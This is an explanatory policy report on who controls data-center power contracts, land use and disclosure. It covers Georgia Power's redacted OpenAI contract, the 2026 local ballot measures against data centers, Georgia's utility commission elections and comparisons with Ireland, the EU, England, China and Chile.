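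Companies can also conceal their involvement by using a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Meta used one called Laidley LLC for its large data center in Louisiana. The customer in the Saline power contracts is Green Chile Ventures, a name that gives residents no indication that Oracle or OpenAI is involved. Subsidiaries are a normal way to limit a company's liability, and officials often know who owns them, but neighbors and journalists may not find out until the land deals are done.

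### A contract with every page blacked out

The public version of Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI is completely redacted, as are those of the six contracts before it. Commissioners and their staff can read the full text. Georgia Power said in its filing letter that the terms were sensitive, contained competitive information and were covered by a nondisclosure agreement.

The argument about competition has some merit. Large customers in Georgia, unlike households, can choose their electricity supplier, so a rival that knew Georgia Power's price could undercut it. If Georgia Power lost such customers, households would lose those customers' help in paying the grid's fixed costs. The next data center could also demand the same deal as OpenAI.

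But this is a much better reason to hide a price than to hide a whole contract. Jeff Beauvais of the environmental group One Hundred Miles told the commission that full redaction "strains credulity" when the location and peak demand are already public, according to The Current GA (2026). Georgia Power could probably publish the contract's length, the kind of collateral and the rules for leaving early without revealing much. The nondisclosure agreement is the company's weakest reason for redaction, because it chose to sign the agreement.

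Nobody outside the process can check even basic claims about the contract terms. According to The Current GA (2026), Hubbard said in June that the 2025 rules let a company leave after four years of payments instead of 15. A household would want to know whether OpenAI's contract has such an exit.

The commission has mostly accepted the utility's labels. In July 2025 it rejected a challenge to them, but told its staff to recommend what Georgia Power should make public in future cases (AJC, 2025). A separate settlement keeps the cost of serving large customers secret until 2028, which NRDC criticizes in *Georgia PSC Vote Keeps Public in the Dark About Energy Rates*. NRDC (2026) sent the staff a letter asking them to object to the OpenAI contract and warning that by 2028 it may be too late to fix the terms. If the guaranteed payments prove too low, customers or Georgia Power will have to cover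 the difference.

### What is $15 a month worth?

Georgia Power mainly answers its critics by promising a typical household a benefit of $15 a month from 2029 to 2031. It had promised $8.50 in December 2025 and raised the figure to settle the staff's concerns. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County* reports that the company's chief executive, Kim Greene, described this as $180 a year in expected savings.

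The signed promise is narrower than that. In a joint statement published by the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026), the staff and the utility wrote of "downward pressure on rates". Georgia Power will prepare its 2028 price request so that revenue from large customers holds the typical bill at least $15 below what it would otherwise have been. Suppose fuel, storms and new power lines would have added $25 a month. The bill then rises by:

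$25 − $15 = $10 a month.

Georgia Power would have kept its promise even though the household would be paying more. Nobody can observe what the bill would have been without the data centers, so customers have to trust the utility's forecast or the staff's review of it.

The increase to $15 applies only to the extent that the commission approves enough large contracts to use the power supply it authorized in December 2025. When the next data-center contract arrives, the staff will therefore know that objecting to it could reduce households' benefit.

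The second promise concerns data centers that leave early. Georgia Power will not ask households or small businesses to cover the resulting shortfall, but it measures the shortfall across all its data centers together. Suppose one leaves and falls $300 million short of its costs, while the others pay $200 million more than theirs:

$300 million − $200 million = $100 million.

Households do not have to pay the $100 million, but the $200 million surplus that might have lowered their bills has gone to cover the rest of the gap. The formula also uses forecast costs, so this promise does not seem to cover cost overruns on a new power plant.

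These terms are still better than those the staff had in July, and the agreement compares well with what many states have obtained. Georgia Power also agreed to publish a summary of each new contract and a report on its data centers twice a year. Liz Coyle of the consumer group Georgia Watch told the AJC that the statement was "full of 'ifs'" (*Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*, 2026). Winckler's *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract* reports that Maggie Shober of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy wanted to know how Georgia Power calculates the cost of serving a data center. Every promise in the agreement depends on that calculation, which remains secret.

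### Votes in one place, costs in another

Effingham County has roughly 75,000 residents, or about 27,000 households. Georgia Power has 2.8 million customers in 155 counties. Even if every household in Effingham bought its power from the company, they would make up only:

27,000 ÷ 2,800,000 ≈ 1% of its customers.

The county's commissioners can count all the local jobs and property taxes as benefits, while about 99% of any increase in electricity bills would fall on people who can't vote for them. Conversely, a county that refuses a data center avoids the noise and traffic but gives up revenue that might have lowered bills across the state.

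The voters in a statewide election for utility commissioners match the people who pay the costs more closely, though not exactly. The Georgia Public Service Commission doesn't set prices for the cooperatives and city-owned utilities that supply many Georgians, but those customers still vote for its members. The commission also "does not approve data center construction, location or operation", according to its *Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2026). In Effingham, county officials could decide on the buildings and state officials on the electricity, but neither had authority over the models OpenAI will run there.

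Voters have even less say over projects in other states. Memphis residents breathe the exhaust of turbines in Mississippi, and Maryland households help pay for power lines that serve Virginia's data centers. The AI itself can affect people in every state and in other countries, whether or not they live near a data center or use the product.

Airports, prisons and reservoirs raise the same difficulty, and the usual answer is to move the decision to a higher level of government that covers everyone affected. For AI in the United States, that means Congress. But voters have to weigh more other issues when they elect someone to a higher office.

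### One vote for many issues

A single vote, such as one for governor, has to cover many unrelated issues. Political scientists call this bundling, and it can let a politician ignore a clear majority on any issue that few people base their vote on.

Suppose 60% of a state's voters want tougher power contracts for data centers, but only 2% of voters would switch candidates to get them. Another 3% would switch for the construction jobs that easier contracts might bring. A candidate for governor who sides with the 60% gains 2% of voters and loses 3%, so it makes more sense to side with the minority or say nothing.

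Besley and Coate used this reasoning to explain their results on electricity prices. When voters elect commissioners directly, electricity is nearly the only issue in the race, so candidates have a reason to side with consumers. Georgia fits the theory fairly well, since voters angry about their bills removed two incumbent commissioners in 2025. Still, a commissioner's record covers gas plants, storm costs and solar power as well as data centers, and candidates run under party labels. So a voter can't approve of the rate freeze and reject the OpenAI contract on the same ballot.

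*Why Your Electric Bill Is Too High*, a guide from ILSR, which campaigns for local control of energy, advises voters in states with appointed commissions to ask candidates for governor whom they would appoint. That helps a little, but voters who like a candidate's answer must also accept the rest of the platform.

A referendum would let people vote on one issue separately from others, but the US Constitution doesn't provide for national referendums, and the country has never held one. About half the states let citizens put a law on the ballot by petition, but Georgia doesn't.

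Bundling has an advantage, because an official responsible for electricity prices, jobs and taxes has to weigh them against each other, while voters deciding each question separately can choose low prices, new jobs and no new power plants. Bundling also weakens when enough voters care about one issue. As electricity bills rise, candidates for governor have more reason to take a position on data centers.

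### Capture or honest agreement?

Regulatory capture means a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A utility may gain hundreds of millions of dollars from one decision, so it hires lawyers and attends every hearing. Each customer loses only a few dollars, so stays home. The regulator can then hear mainly from the utility without anyone breaking the law.

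Industry jobs can also influence regulators. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Georgia Power agrees electric bill deal with regulators*, Charles Hua of the nonprofit PowerLines believes that many regulators come from utilities or hope to join one later, and so hesitate to confront them. In Ohio, two former chairmen of the state's commission took jobs in the electricity industry. Todd Snitchler, chairman until 2014, later headed the trade association of competitive power producers, and Asim Haque, chairman until 2019, left for the grid operator PJM. Neither move is evidence that the man did anyone a favor, and a state that barred its regulators from working in the industry would have trouble finding people who understand it.

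Haque's successor, Sam Randazzo, was accused of bribery, which is rarer than capture and easier to prove. The utility FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 that it had paid him $4.3 million shortly before he became chairman, in return for official action on its behalf. Randazzo denied wrongdoing and died before his trial.

A regulator that agrees with a utility may have been persuaded rather than captured by the industry. One test would be to compare commissioners who later took industry jobs with colleagues who heard the same cases but took no such job. If the first group voted for the utility more often, capture would be the more likely explanation. Another test would be whether a commission regularly sets aside its own staff's evidence, and whether it wins terms that the utility resisted.

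Georgia's record points both ways. During the hearings on the 9,885 MW expansion, the commission's staff found that signed contracts justified only about a third of it. They warned that the utility could be left looking for over $3 billion a year to pay for plants it didn't need, according to GPB (2025). The commission then approved the full amount under a settlement. That looks like capture, but the settlement included the $8.50 promise, and the later contract with OpenAI would by itself use a large part of the new supply:

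3,210 ÷ 9,885 ≈ 32%.

The OpenAI contract looks less like capture. The staff threatened to object and got better terms. Alicia Johnson, a Democrat who had just won her seat because voters were angry about the utility's prices, supported the agreement, and so did the Republican chairman. Hubbard, who had urged the staff to object, later called the new terms a further guarantee for customers but noted that enforcing it would take three votes.

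The December decision may explain the commission's acceptance of OpenAI better than anyone's loyalties do. Once the commission had authorized the power plants, households were better off if large customers came to pay for them, so even a commissioner who had opposed the expansion had a reason to accept OpenAI. Only people who have read the contract can judge whether OpenAI will pay enough.

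## What happened when voters did get a vote?

Residents of Effingham County had no direct vote on OpenAI's data center, but people in dozens of other places voted on data centers in 2026. They decided 47 local ballot measures by early November and chose the more restrictive side in 46. Georgians also gave Democrats control of the commission that regulates Georgia Power. Voters therefore have considerable influence over where companies build, at least in places that allow such votes. They have less influence over who pays for the electricity, and no measure gave them any say in what companies do with their compute.

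### Forty-one measures in ten states

The first vote was in April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a city of about 12,000 people where Vantage Data Centers was building a campus for OpenAI and Oracle. It was apparently the country's first municipal referendum of its kind, according to *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). Residents voted to require voter approval for tax incentives, a rule that affects future projects more than the campus that provoked the vote. MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, reports that data center opponents elsewhere turned to ballot measures after Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium later that month.

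Five more local votes followed before November, and all went against data centers. Then came 41 measures on November 3. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, a count for the election website Ballotpedia, sorts them roughly as follows:

| What the measure proposed | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
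| Partial ban, such as one on large sites | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Zoning rules for unzoned land | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Passed |
| Voter approval of large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Passed |
| Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
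| Advisory statement in favor | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Permission to use particular land for data centers | 5 | Wilmington, Ohio (4); Boulder City, Nevada | Failed |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Failed |
| Extra review of industrial projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Failed |

Nine of the 41 were advisory, so officials may ignore them. Of the other 32, opponents of data centers won 31.

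CNBC also counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) gives "nearly 40" and links to Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The tracker includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centers, while a broader list can include rules for any large development. The opinion article *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) refers to thirteen states, probably because it draws on a list for the whole year.

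CNBC described all 41 ballot measures as proposals to restrict construction, but 13 would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. Voters rejected all 13, so they were not just approving whatever was on the ballot.

Harwood was the exception. Its voters rejected an extra review requirement for industrial developments when the company Applied Digital was already building a data center there. Bloomberg called Harwood the only town that voted in favor of data centers in a headline, but no community in the country voted on November 3 to approve a data center.

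Three more votes were planned for December. Two in Clarksville, Arkansas, were on bonds for data centers, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, was on a ban on them.

### Ohio's charter amendments

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, partly because its constitution lets residents of cities and villages propose an amendment to the local charter by collecting signatures from 10% of voters. A charter works like a local constitution, so the council cannot repeal an amendment without going back to the voters.

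Conserve Ohio, a grassroots group with members from both parties, backed ten such amendments, and all passed. Jessica Baker, one of its founders, told Ruddock that the amendments in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton each won more than 70% of the vote. Mahoney reports that across all the measures in the country, 77% of voters opposed data center development.

The amendments differ in what they prohibit. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). That limit allows most traditional data centers but excludes any like Amazon's campus in Indiana, whose computing hardware alone draws about 40 times as much. Trapnell lists outright bans in five other Ohio communities, while Ballotpedia counts only three full bans in the state because it classes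 a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

Grove City, near Columbus, chose a different method. A development there now needs voters' approval if it would cover more than 50 acres, use more than 20 MW, or take more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville requires a vote on any project above $450 million at a former General Motors site where a developer had proposed a data center. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, that threshold is very low for an AI company:

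$450 million ÷ $44 billion per GW ≈ 0.01 GW, or 10 MW.

These two rules give residents a vote on the individual project, which Saline Township's residents never had. Unlike a flat ban, they also give a developer a reason to try to win a majority by offering lower noise limits, more tax revenue or a promise about electricity bills.

A statewide measure would reach much further than a local one. Organizers in Ohio proposed a constitutional ban on data centers of more than 25 MW, and MultiState noted in May that 23 states allow citizens to put such measures on the ballot. But by August, Ballotpedia (2026) had found only two statewide proposals anywhere, and the November votes were all local.

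### Georgia's commission changes hands

Georgians elect their utility commissioners, though they cannot petition for a state law. In November 2025, Democrats Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson defeated two Republican incumbents. Each won nearly 900,000 votes and finished more than 300,000 ahead, according to Spotlight South Cobb News' *Rate hikes and energy costs drive rare Democratic wins in Georgia PSC*. Each took about 60% of the vote in a state where elections between the two parties are usually close.

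Both had campaigned on electricity bills. The all-Republican commission had approved six rate increases in three years, which together added $43 a month to the average household's bill. According to News From The States, Republicans blamed the election's timing, since the commission races shared the ballot with local elections in heavily Democratic cities. That is plausible, because an off-year ballot can change who turns out, but the rate increases also gave voters an unusually clear reason to be angry with the incumbents.

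A year later, Hubbard won a full six-year term and Shelia Edwards took an open seat from the Republicans. The Democrats will have a 3–2 majority from January 2027. The open seat had belonged to Tricia Pridemore, who gave it up to run for Congress. She lost and now works for a company that builds data centers, according to Sanders (2026), *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*.

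Outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two races, and the better-funded side lost. *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026) reports that pro-industry groups put over $3 million behind Edwards's opponent, Josh Tolbert, while climate groups raised more than $2 million for Hubbard, Edwards and other Democrats.

It is hard to say how much data centers affected the outcome. Democrats won the governorship and other statewide offices in Georgia on the same night, so Edwards might have won even if the state had no data centers. A fairer test would be whether she and Hubbard won a larger share of the vote than other Democrats on the ballot. The 2025 result is better evidence that voters were angry about electricity, because no governor or senator was on that ballot to draw them to the polls. But they were angry mainly about their bills, which Georgia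 Power's earlier costs had raised more than data centers had.

Democrats last controlled the commission in 2002, though news reports differ, with some saying 30 years ago, others more than 20, and one 2006. That June, Governor Roy Barnes filled a vacancy with a Democrat, Earleen Sizemore, and turned a 3–2 Republican majority into a Democratic one, as AccessWDUN's *Barnes taps ex-legislator for PSC, giving board Democrat majority* reported at the time. She and another Democrat lost their seats that November, and their Republican successors took over in January 2003. The new Democratic majority will be the first in 24 years.

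The other dates refer to different events. Republicans first took control in the mid-1990s, so "30 years" is about right if one ignores the few months after Barnes's appointment. The last Democrat of that era left at the end of 2006, and Republicans then held every seat until 2026.

### What can the new majority undo?

The commission can do little about the largest decisions of the past few years. Georgia Power's customers are already paying for two new nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle, a project that ran far over budget. Hubbard said in 95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills* (2026) that the commission "can't un-ring the bell of Plant Vogtle". A utility that spent money with its regulator's approval can generally recover it from customers, and would sue a later commission that refused to allow this.

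The 9,885 MW expansion that the old commission authorized in December 2025 is slightly less final, because Georgia Power has yet to build much of it. But canceling a half-built plant leaves customers paying for something that produces no electricity. The OpenAI contract near Savannah has been in effect since August 2026, and the commission would need strong legal grounds to reopen it.

The commission has more freedom over future decisions. It created the rule that lets a data-center contract take effect without a vote, so three commissioners could replace that rule with one that requires a vote. They could also order Georgia Power to publish more of each contract. In 2028 the commission will rule on the company's next price request, in which the company must honor its promise of $15 a month for a typical household. Democrats will then have the three votes needed to enforce that promise.

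Hubbard's first priority is a series of hearings on why bills are so high, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026). He also wants data centers to cover their "incremental costs", meaning the costs the utility would not have without them. That standard would protect households from an increase, but it wouldn't lower their bills. If serving a data center adds $300 million a year to the utility's costs and the data center pays exactly that amount, everyone else pays the same as before. For bills to fall, the data center also has to pay something toward plants and lines that already exist.

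The three Democrats may not always agree. Johnson and Hubbard, for example, disagreed over the OpenAI contract. Their majority should last through 2030 unless a member leaves early, because both seats up for election in 2028 are held by Republicans. Kristin Phillips, who studies energy costs at Emory University, expects the commission's decisions to change immediately but household bills to take longer.

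### Governors who called for a pause

At least three candidates who had called for pauses on data centers won governorships in November: Gina Hinojosa in Texas, Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine. Ruddock wrote two days after the election that Kansas and Alaska also looked likely to have elected governors who favored pauses.

Maine seems the most likely to turn the promise into law. With Pingree in office, lawmakers could pass a bill like the one vetoed in April without needing the votes to override a veto. But Maine has few data centers, so the law would have little effect on frontier AI companies.

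Texas would matter far more. In July, Hinojosa called on Governor Greg Abbott to halt projects until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions, and Abbott ordered a partial pause in August. The legislature will already be in session when she takes office in January, but getting a law through it will be harder because Republicans kept the Senate in November, although Democrats won the House. She also won't immediately control the state's utility commission, because its members serve staggered terms.

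In Georgia, Bottoms will face a Republican senate, and the elected commission, not she, has authority over power contracts. She could press state agencies to slow environmental permits, as the governors of New York and Oregon have done. A ban on construction would probably require the legislature's approval.

Several new US senators also campaigned on the issue. Sherrod Brown of Ohio called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan supports federal regulation of the industry and a moratorium in Ypsilanti Township. James Talarico of Texas wants to end his state's sales tax exemption for data centers, though as a US senator he will have no vote on state taxes. Good Jobs First projects that the exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion.

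None of these victories clearly shows what voters thought of data centers, because they were also choosing between parties in a year when Democrats gained at least 262 state legislative seats. Ruddock lists grocery prices, corruption and immigration enforcement among voters' other concerns.

### What did the industry's money buy?

Leading the Future, the AI industry's best-known political fund, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It is a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its major donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Groups linked to it spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona, and an affiliate, Build American AI, advertised heavily in Ohio.

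Ruddock thinks the industry's groups achieved little with the money they spent. In Ohio, Brown won and every local measure to restrict data centers passed. Fortune reports that Elon Musk spent at least $225 million in Texas and Hinojosa still won.

The spending may still have had an effect. Political groups often spend on races they fear losing, and a candidate who lost by four points might have lost by six without the advertisements. The national swing toward Democrats would also have outweighed a modest effect. But the results show that money couldn't reverse public opinion on data centers where the question was on the ballot.

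Political spending may help the industry more between elections than during them. A legislator who has seen a super PAC spend millions against a colleague may decide not to sponsor an AI safety bill, and election results wouldn't show that effect. Most voters also know less about compute thresholds than about a nearby construction site, so spending can more easily shape their views on thresholds.

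### Do other voters agree?

The places that held ballot measures don't represent the country as a whole. More than half of November's measures began with citizens' petitions, and people rarely spend weeks collecting signatures in a town where they expect to lose. Towns that want a data center usually approve it without a public vote. Umatilla, Oregon, would probably have voted very differently from Granville, Ohio.

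None of the three largest AI sites is in the ten states that had measures, and Virginia, the largest data-center market, had no measure either.

Polls avoid this problem because the pollster chooses whom to ask. In October 2026, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to Trapnell. That is close to the vote in the towns with charter amendments, so those towns may be less unusual than one would expect. But the questions were different, and a respondent who wants a pause while the state writes rules might still vote against a permanent ban.

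National opinion seemed more divided a year earlier. In a 2025 survey by Heatmap Pro, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center near them, and about as many said they would oppose one. Opposition may have grown since then as electricity bills rose and more projects appeared, but a question about a hypothetical data center nearby isn't directly comparable with one about a statewide pause.

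The results of the 13 favorable measures are the strongest sign that opposition goes beyond a few activists. Seven of them were nonbinding advisory votes on supporting data centers, and voters rejected all seven.

### How long will the results last?

An Ohio charter amendment binds only the city or village that adopted it, so a developer can look for land in a neighboring township. Moving becomes harder where many nearby communities adopt limits at once, as in parts of Ohio. But a company will build less compute overall only if it runs out of suitable places, and most of the country has held no vote.

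Timing also limits what a vote can do. Port Washington's referendum did not stop the campus already under construction, while the votes in Wilmington, Boulder City and Ashville came early enough to block a step that data centers needed.

Developers can sue, but voter-approval rules have a good legal foundation. In 1976 the US Supreme Court upheld a charter rule in Eastlake, Ohio, that required 55% of voters to approve any change in land use. The Court said an owner could still challenge a particular result as arbitrary. Outright bans may be more vulnerable, especially in states with a rule against exclusionary zoning, such as Michigan.

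State legislatures are probably a greater threat to local measures than lawsuits are. In November 2014, 59% of voters in Denton, Texas, voted to ban fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, within the city. The next spring the legislature took away cities' power to ban it, and Denton repealed its ban. Ohio's cities are likewise vulnerable, because the state constitution lets them govern themselves but general state laws override any city regulations that conflict with them. In 2015 the Ohio Supreme Court used that principle to stop Munroe Falls from enforcing its rules against an oil well that the state had licensed.

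Ohio's legislature could override towns' bans on data centers, though the elections have made that politically riskier. A lawmaker who votes to override a ban would be opposing a measure that may have won 70% of the vote in their own district.

Even a limit that survives all this restricts the size of a building, not the work done inside it. The training run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example would take about 130 days in a data center at Sunbury's limit, so a frontier company would train the model somewhere else. Sunbury's residents would be spared the noise and the power lines, but they would have no more say than before over the model, which the company could still build.

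## How do other countries divide the control?

In March 2022, elected councillors in South Dublin, an Irish county with more than 30 data centers, voted to ban new ones for six years. Voters in several Ohio towns made much the same decision in 2026. The Irish ban lasted only months because a national minister ordered the council to reverse it. Ireland has no states, so American federalism can't explain why the minister was able to overrule the council.

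The table compares five arrangements:

| | Who can refuse power or land | What companies must disclose | What voters and residents can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Grid operators, under an appointed regulator's rules; councils and a national planning body | Energy and water data under EU rules; progress on renewable supply | Elect councillors, whom a minister can overrule; object to plans; sue |
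| European Union | Member states, not the EU itself | Yearly energy and water data for sites of 500 kW or more | Comment on draft rules; elect the European Parliament, which can block them |
| England | Network companies set connection dates; councils decide on land unless a minister takes over | Company-wide energy use; site details in planning documents | Elect councillors and members of Parliament; object to plans; sue |
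| China | State planners and state-owned grid companies | Energy use, mainly to officials | Comment on some environmental reviews |
| Chile | For environmental permits, a regional commission | Environmental effects, when applying for the permit | Comment; sue; in Cerrillos, a nonbinding vote |

### Ireland's closed grid around Dublin

Data centers used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. That is about the same share as in Oregon.

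In Ireland, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) sets the rules for connecting data centers to the grid. An answer to a parliamentary question describes the CRU as accountable to a parliamentary committee "and not the Minister" (Oireachtas, 2024). In November 2021 the CRU told the grid operators to consider each data center's location, whether it could bring its own power supply, and whether it could cut its power use on request.

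The government maintains that this was not a moratorium. But two months later EirGrid, the state-owned company that runs the transmission grid, confirmed that it would not connect any new data centers in Dublin for the foreseeable future, the broadcaster RTÉ reported. Projects already in the pipeline could continue. EirGrid had issued seven warnings about tight electricity supplies within 12 months.

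The CRU replaced these rules on December 12, 2025. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main conditions for a new data center with a connection of about 10 MW or more:

- It must provide power plants or storage, on site or nearby, to match the full size of its connection, and can't draw full power until they are ready.
- Within six years of connecting, at least 80% of its yearly demand must come from additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland.
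- If it misses either target, the grid operators can reduce its connection or make its supply interruptible.

The renewable requirement is demanding. A 100 MW data center running at 80% of capacity uses about 700 GWh a year, so it needs 560 GWh from new renewable projects. If an Irish wind farm produces 30% of its maximum output on average, the data center needs one of about:

560,000 MWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.3) ≈ 213 MW.

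FERC rejected most of a similar plan from PJM, partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority. Ireland's CRU regulates the country's whole grid, so it could impose its rule without such a dispute.

The new policy has opened little of the grid to data centres. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) still treats greater Dublin as "fully constrained". The surge of current during a network fault already strains Dublin's equipment, and the power plants that the policy requires would increase that surge. EirGrid found room for 150 to 300 MW in total around Galway, Limerick and Cork, and advises developers to assume that connections there will wait until the mid-2030s. The computing hardware at Amazon's Indiana campus draws more than three times the upper figure.

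Ireland had already contracted to supply about 2 GW of data centers, which at full use would make up nearly a third of national demand. Those contracts and the state of the grid will probably do more than the 2025 policy to determine how much computing power Ireland hosts over the next decade.

Three environmental groups are challenging the policy in the High Court. They argue that the rules breach Ireland's climate law by letting data centers rely on fossil fuels for six years (The Irish Times, *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy*, 2026). They also object that the 80% target leaves out backup generation (ClientEarth, *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision*, 2026). At a hearing in November, the CRU's lawyers replied that its primary role is to protect security of supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate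 legislation with data centre framework*, 2026).

Binding climate targets give Irish campaigners a legal argument that opponents of the Saline Township or Effingham County projects lacked. But if the campaigners win, the policy will probably go back to the same appointed regulator.

### The ban that a minister reversed

South Dublin's councillors banned data center development through the county development plan, which works much like a zoning ordinance. Ireland's planning regulator objected that they had no "robust planning rationale" for a blanket ban and that national policy was to attract data centers. When the councillors kept the ban, the minister for planning, Peter Burke, ordered the council to remove it, according to The Irish Times' *South Dublin County Council ordered to reverse ban on developing data centres* (2022). The public had two weeks to comment. DatacenterDynamics' *Dublin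 council folds to ministerial order to overturn data center ban* reports that the council's chief executive then carried out the order against the councillors' wishes, ending any chance of a court challenge by the council.

The council could still refuse individual projects. It turned down two data centers that the company EdgeConneX proposed, partly because the grid lacked capacity. Echo Live's *Data centre operator successfully challenges decision to refuse it planning permission* reports that EdgeConneX had that decision overturned.

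Saline Township gave way to a developer's lawsuit, whereas in Ireland the national government removed South Dublin's ban itself. This is faster and clearer than a lawsuit, and voters can at least identify the minister responsible. But South Dublin's voters are only a small part of the national electorate that could vote his government out.

### What does the EU make public?

The EU regulates AI models through its AI Act, but its member states decide whether a data center gets land and electricity. The EU's main energy rule for data centers requires those with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database every year.

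The European Commission publishes only aggregated results, so residents can't use them to look up the data center nearest their home. *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) cites an April 2026 Guardian investigation that found American technology companies had successfully lobbied the EU to keep emissions data secret.

A draft that the European Commission published in July 2026 would give every data center covered by the reporting duty a public label with grades from A to G, like the energy label on a refrigerator. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) gives August 15, 2027 as the deadline for the first labels. When that paper was published, member states and the European Parliament still had to approve the draft.

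One grade would measure water use and the other power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total electricity used by the site ÷ electricity used by its computing equipment.

A site with no cooling or other overhead would score 1. A score of 1.15 or less gets an A, and a score above 1.90 gets a G. The grade doesn't depend on size, so a site with 1,000 MW of computing equipment and 150 MW of overhead would get an A, while one with 1 MW of each would get a G.

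PUE can also get worse when a site saves electricity. Suppose a data center uses 10 MW for computing and 2 MW for cooling, a PUE of 1.2. It then moves the same work onto fewer servers, which cuts computing to 8 MW and cooling to 1.8 MW. Its total use falls from 12 MW to 9.8 MW, but its PUE rises:

9.8 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.23.

Onitiu and colleagues argue that a company can therefore expand without limit and still report good scores, which follows from the formula. They also think the scores encourage companies to build larger sites. This is harder to accept, because demand for AI gives companies a far stronger reason to build them, and they have no data to separate the two motives.

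For a town deciding on a data center, the site's total electricity and water use would be more useful than either grade. Linklaters' list of what the label would show doesn't include total consumption, though it does include the site's energy source and whether the site can help the grid by adjusting its use. The draft sets no minimum standard, so a site graded G could keep operating. The Commission is studying minimum standards separately.

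### England's ministers can take over

In England an elected council normally decides whether a developer may build a data center. If the council refuses, the developer can appeal to the national government, where a planning inspector usually decides the case. A minister can take over the appeal, or "call in" an application before the council has decided it. Since January 2026 developers have also been able to ask the government to treat a large data center as nationally significant, which takes the decision away from the council. Residents can still submit objections and evidence.

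The British government has approved data centers that local councils had refused. In July 2025 Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible for planning, approved one in Iver, a village west of London, over Buckinghamshire Council's refusal. Two campaign groups sued over its effect on the climate, and in early 2026 the government conceded that the approval was unlawful. Ministers must follow the law when they overrule a council, so a court case can delay a project that local voters had no power to stop.

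Ministers have less direct control over electricity. A network company generally has to offer a connection to any customer who asks, but it can set a date years away. In 2022, housing developers in parts of west London learned that they might have to wait until the mid-2030s, partly because data centers had reserved much of the spare capacity. The network company had handled requests largely in the order they arrived, and no elected official had chosen data centers over homes. The government has since designated "AI growth zones", where it promises faster planning and better access to power.

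Britain left the EU before the data-center reporting rules took effect. Large British companies must publish their total energy use in the country, but this doesn't show how much a particular site uses. Planning documents often include a site's expected power demand, so residents may learn more about a project before construction than after it opens.

### China moves the computing to the power

China's central planners try to decide where data centers go before companies choose a site. In February 2022 they approved a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", with eight national computing hubs. Four are in or near the crowded regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu. The others are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, which have more land and cheaper power. Work that can tolerate a short delay, such as storing data or training a model, is supposed to move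 west, while services that need an instant response stay near their users.

Officials can enforce this because they control most of what a data center needs. A large project must pass a government review of its energy use before construction, and the state owns the grid companies. The government also limits PUE, and Onitiu and colleagues note that the limits differ between warm and cool regions. Companies report their energy use mainly to officials. Residents can comment on some environmental reviews, but they can't vote out the planners or the leaders who appoint them.

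China also uses electricity prices to influence which chips companies buy. In 2025 several western provinces reportedly cut prices by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese-made chips. Utility commissions in most American states would find this hard to approve because of rules against favoring particular customers.

Central planning hasn't prevented waste in China. Local governments competed to build data centers, many of which attracted few customers, and by 2025 Beijing was planning a national network to sell their unused computing power. American states similarly compete for data centers by offering tax breaks, but companies there bear more of the risk that a building will sit empty.

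### The vote in Cerrillos

Google planned a $200 million data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, and would have cooled it with water from the city's aquifer. Chile had been in drought for about a decade. Residents formed a group called Mosacat and got a question about the project onto a nonbinding local ballot in 2019. The largest share of voters opposed the data center, according to TIME.

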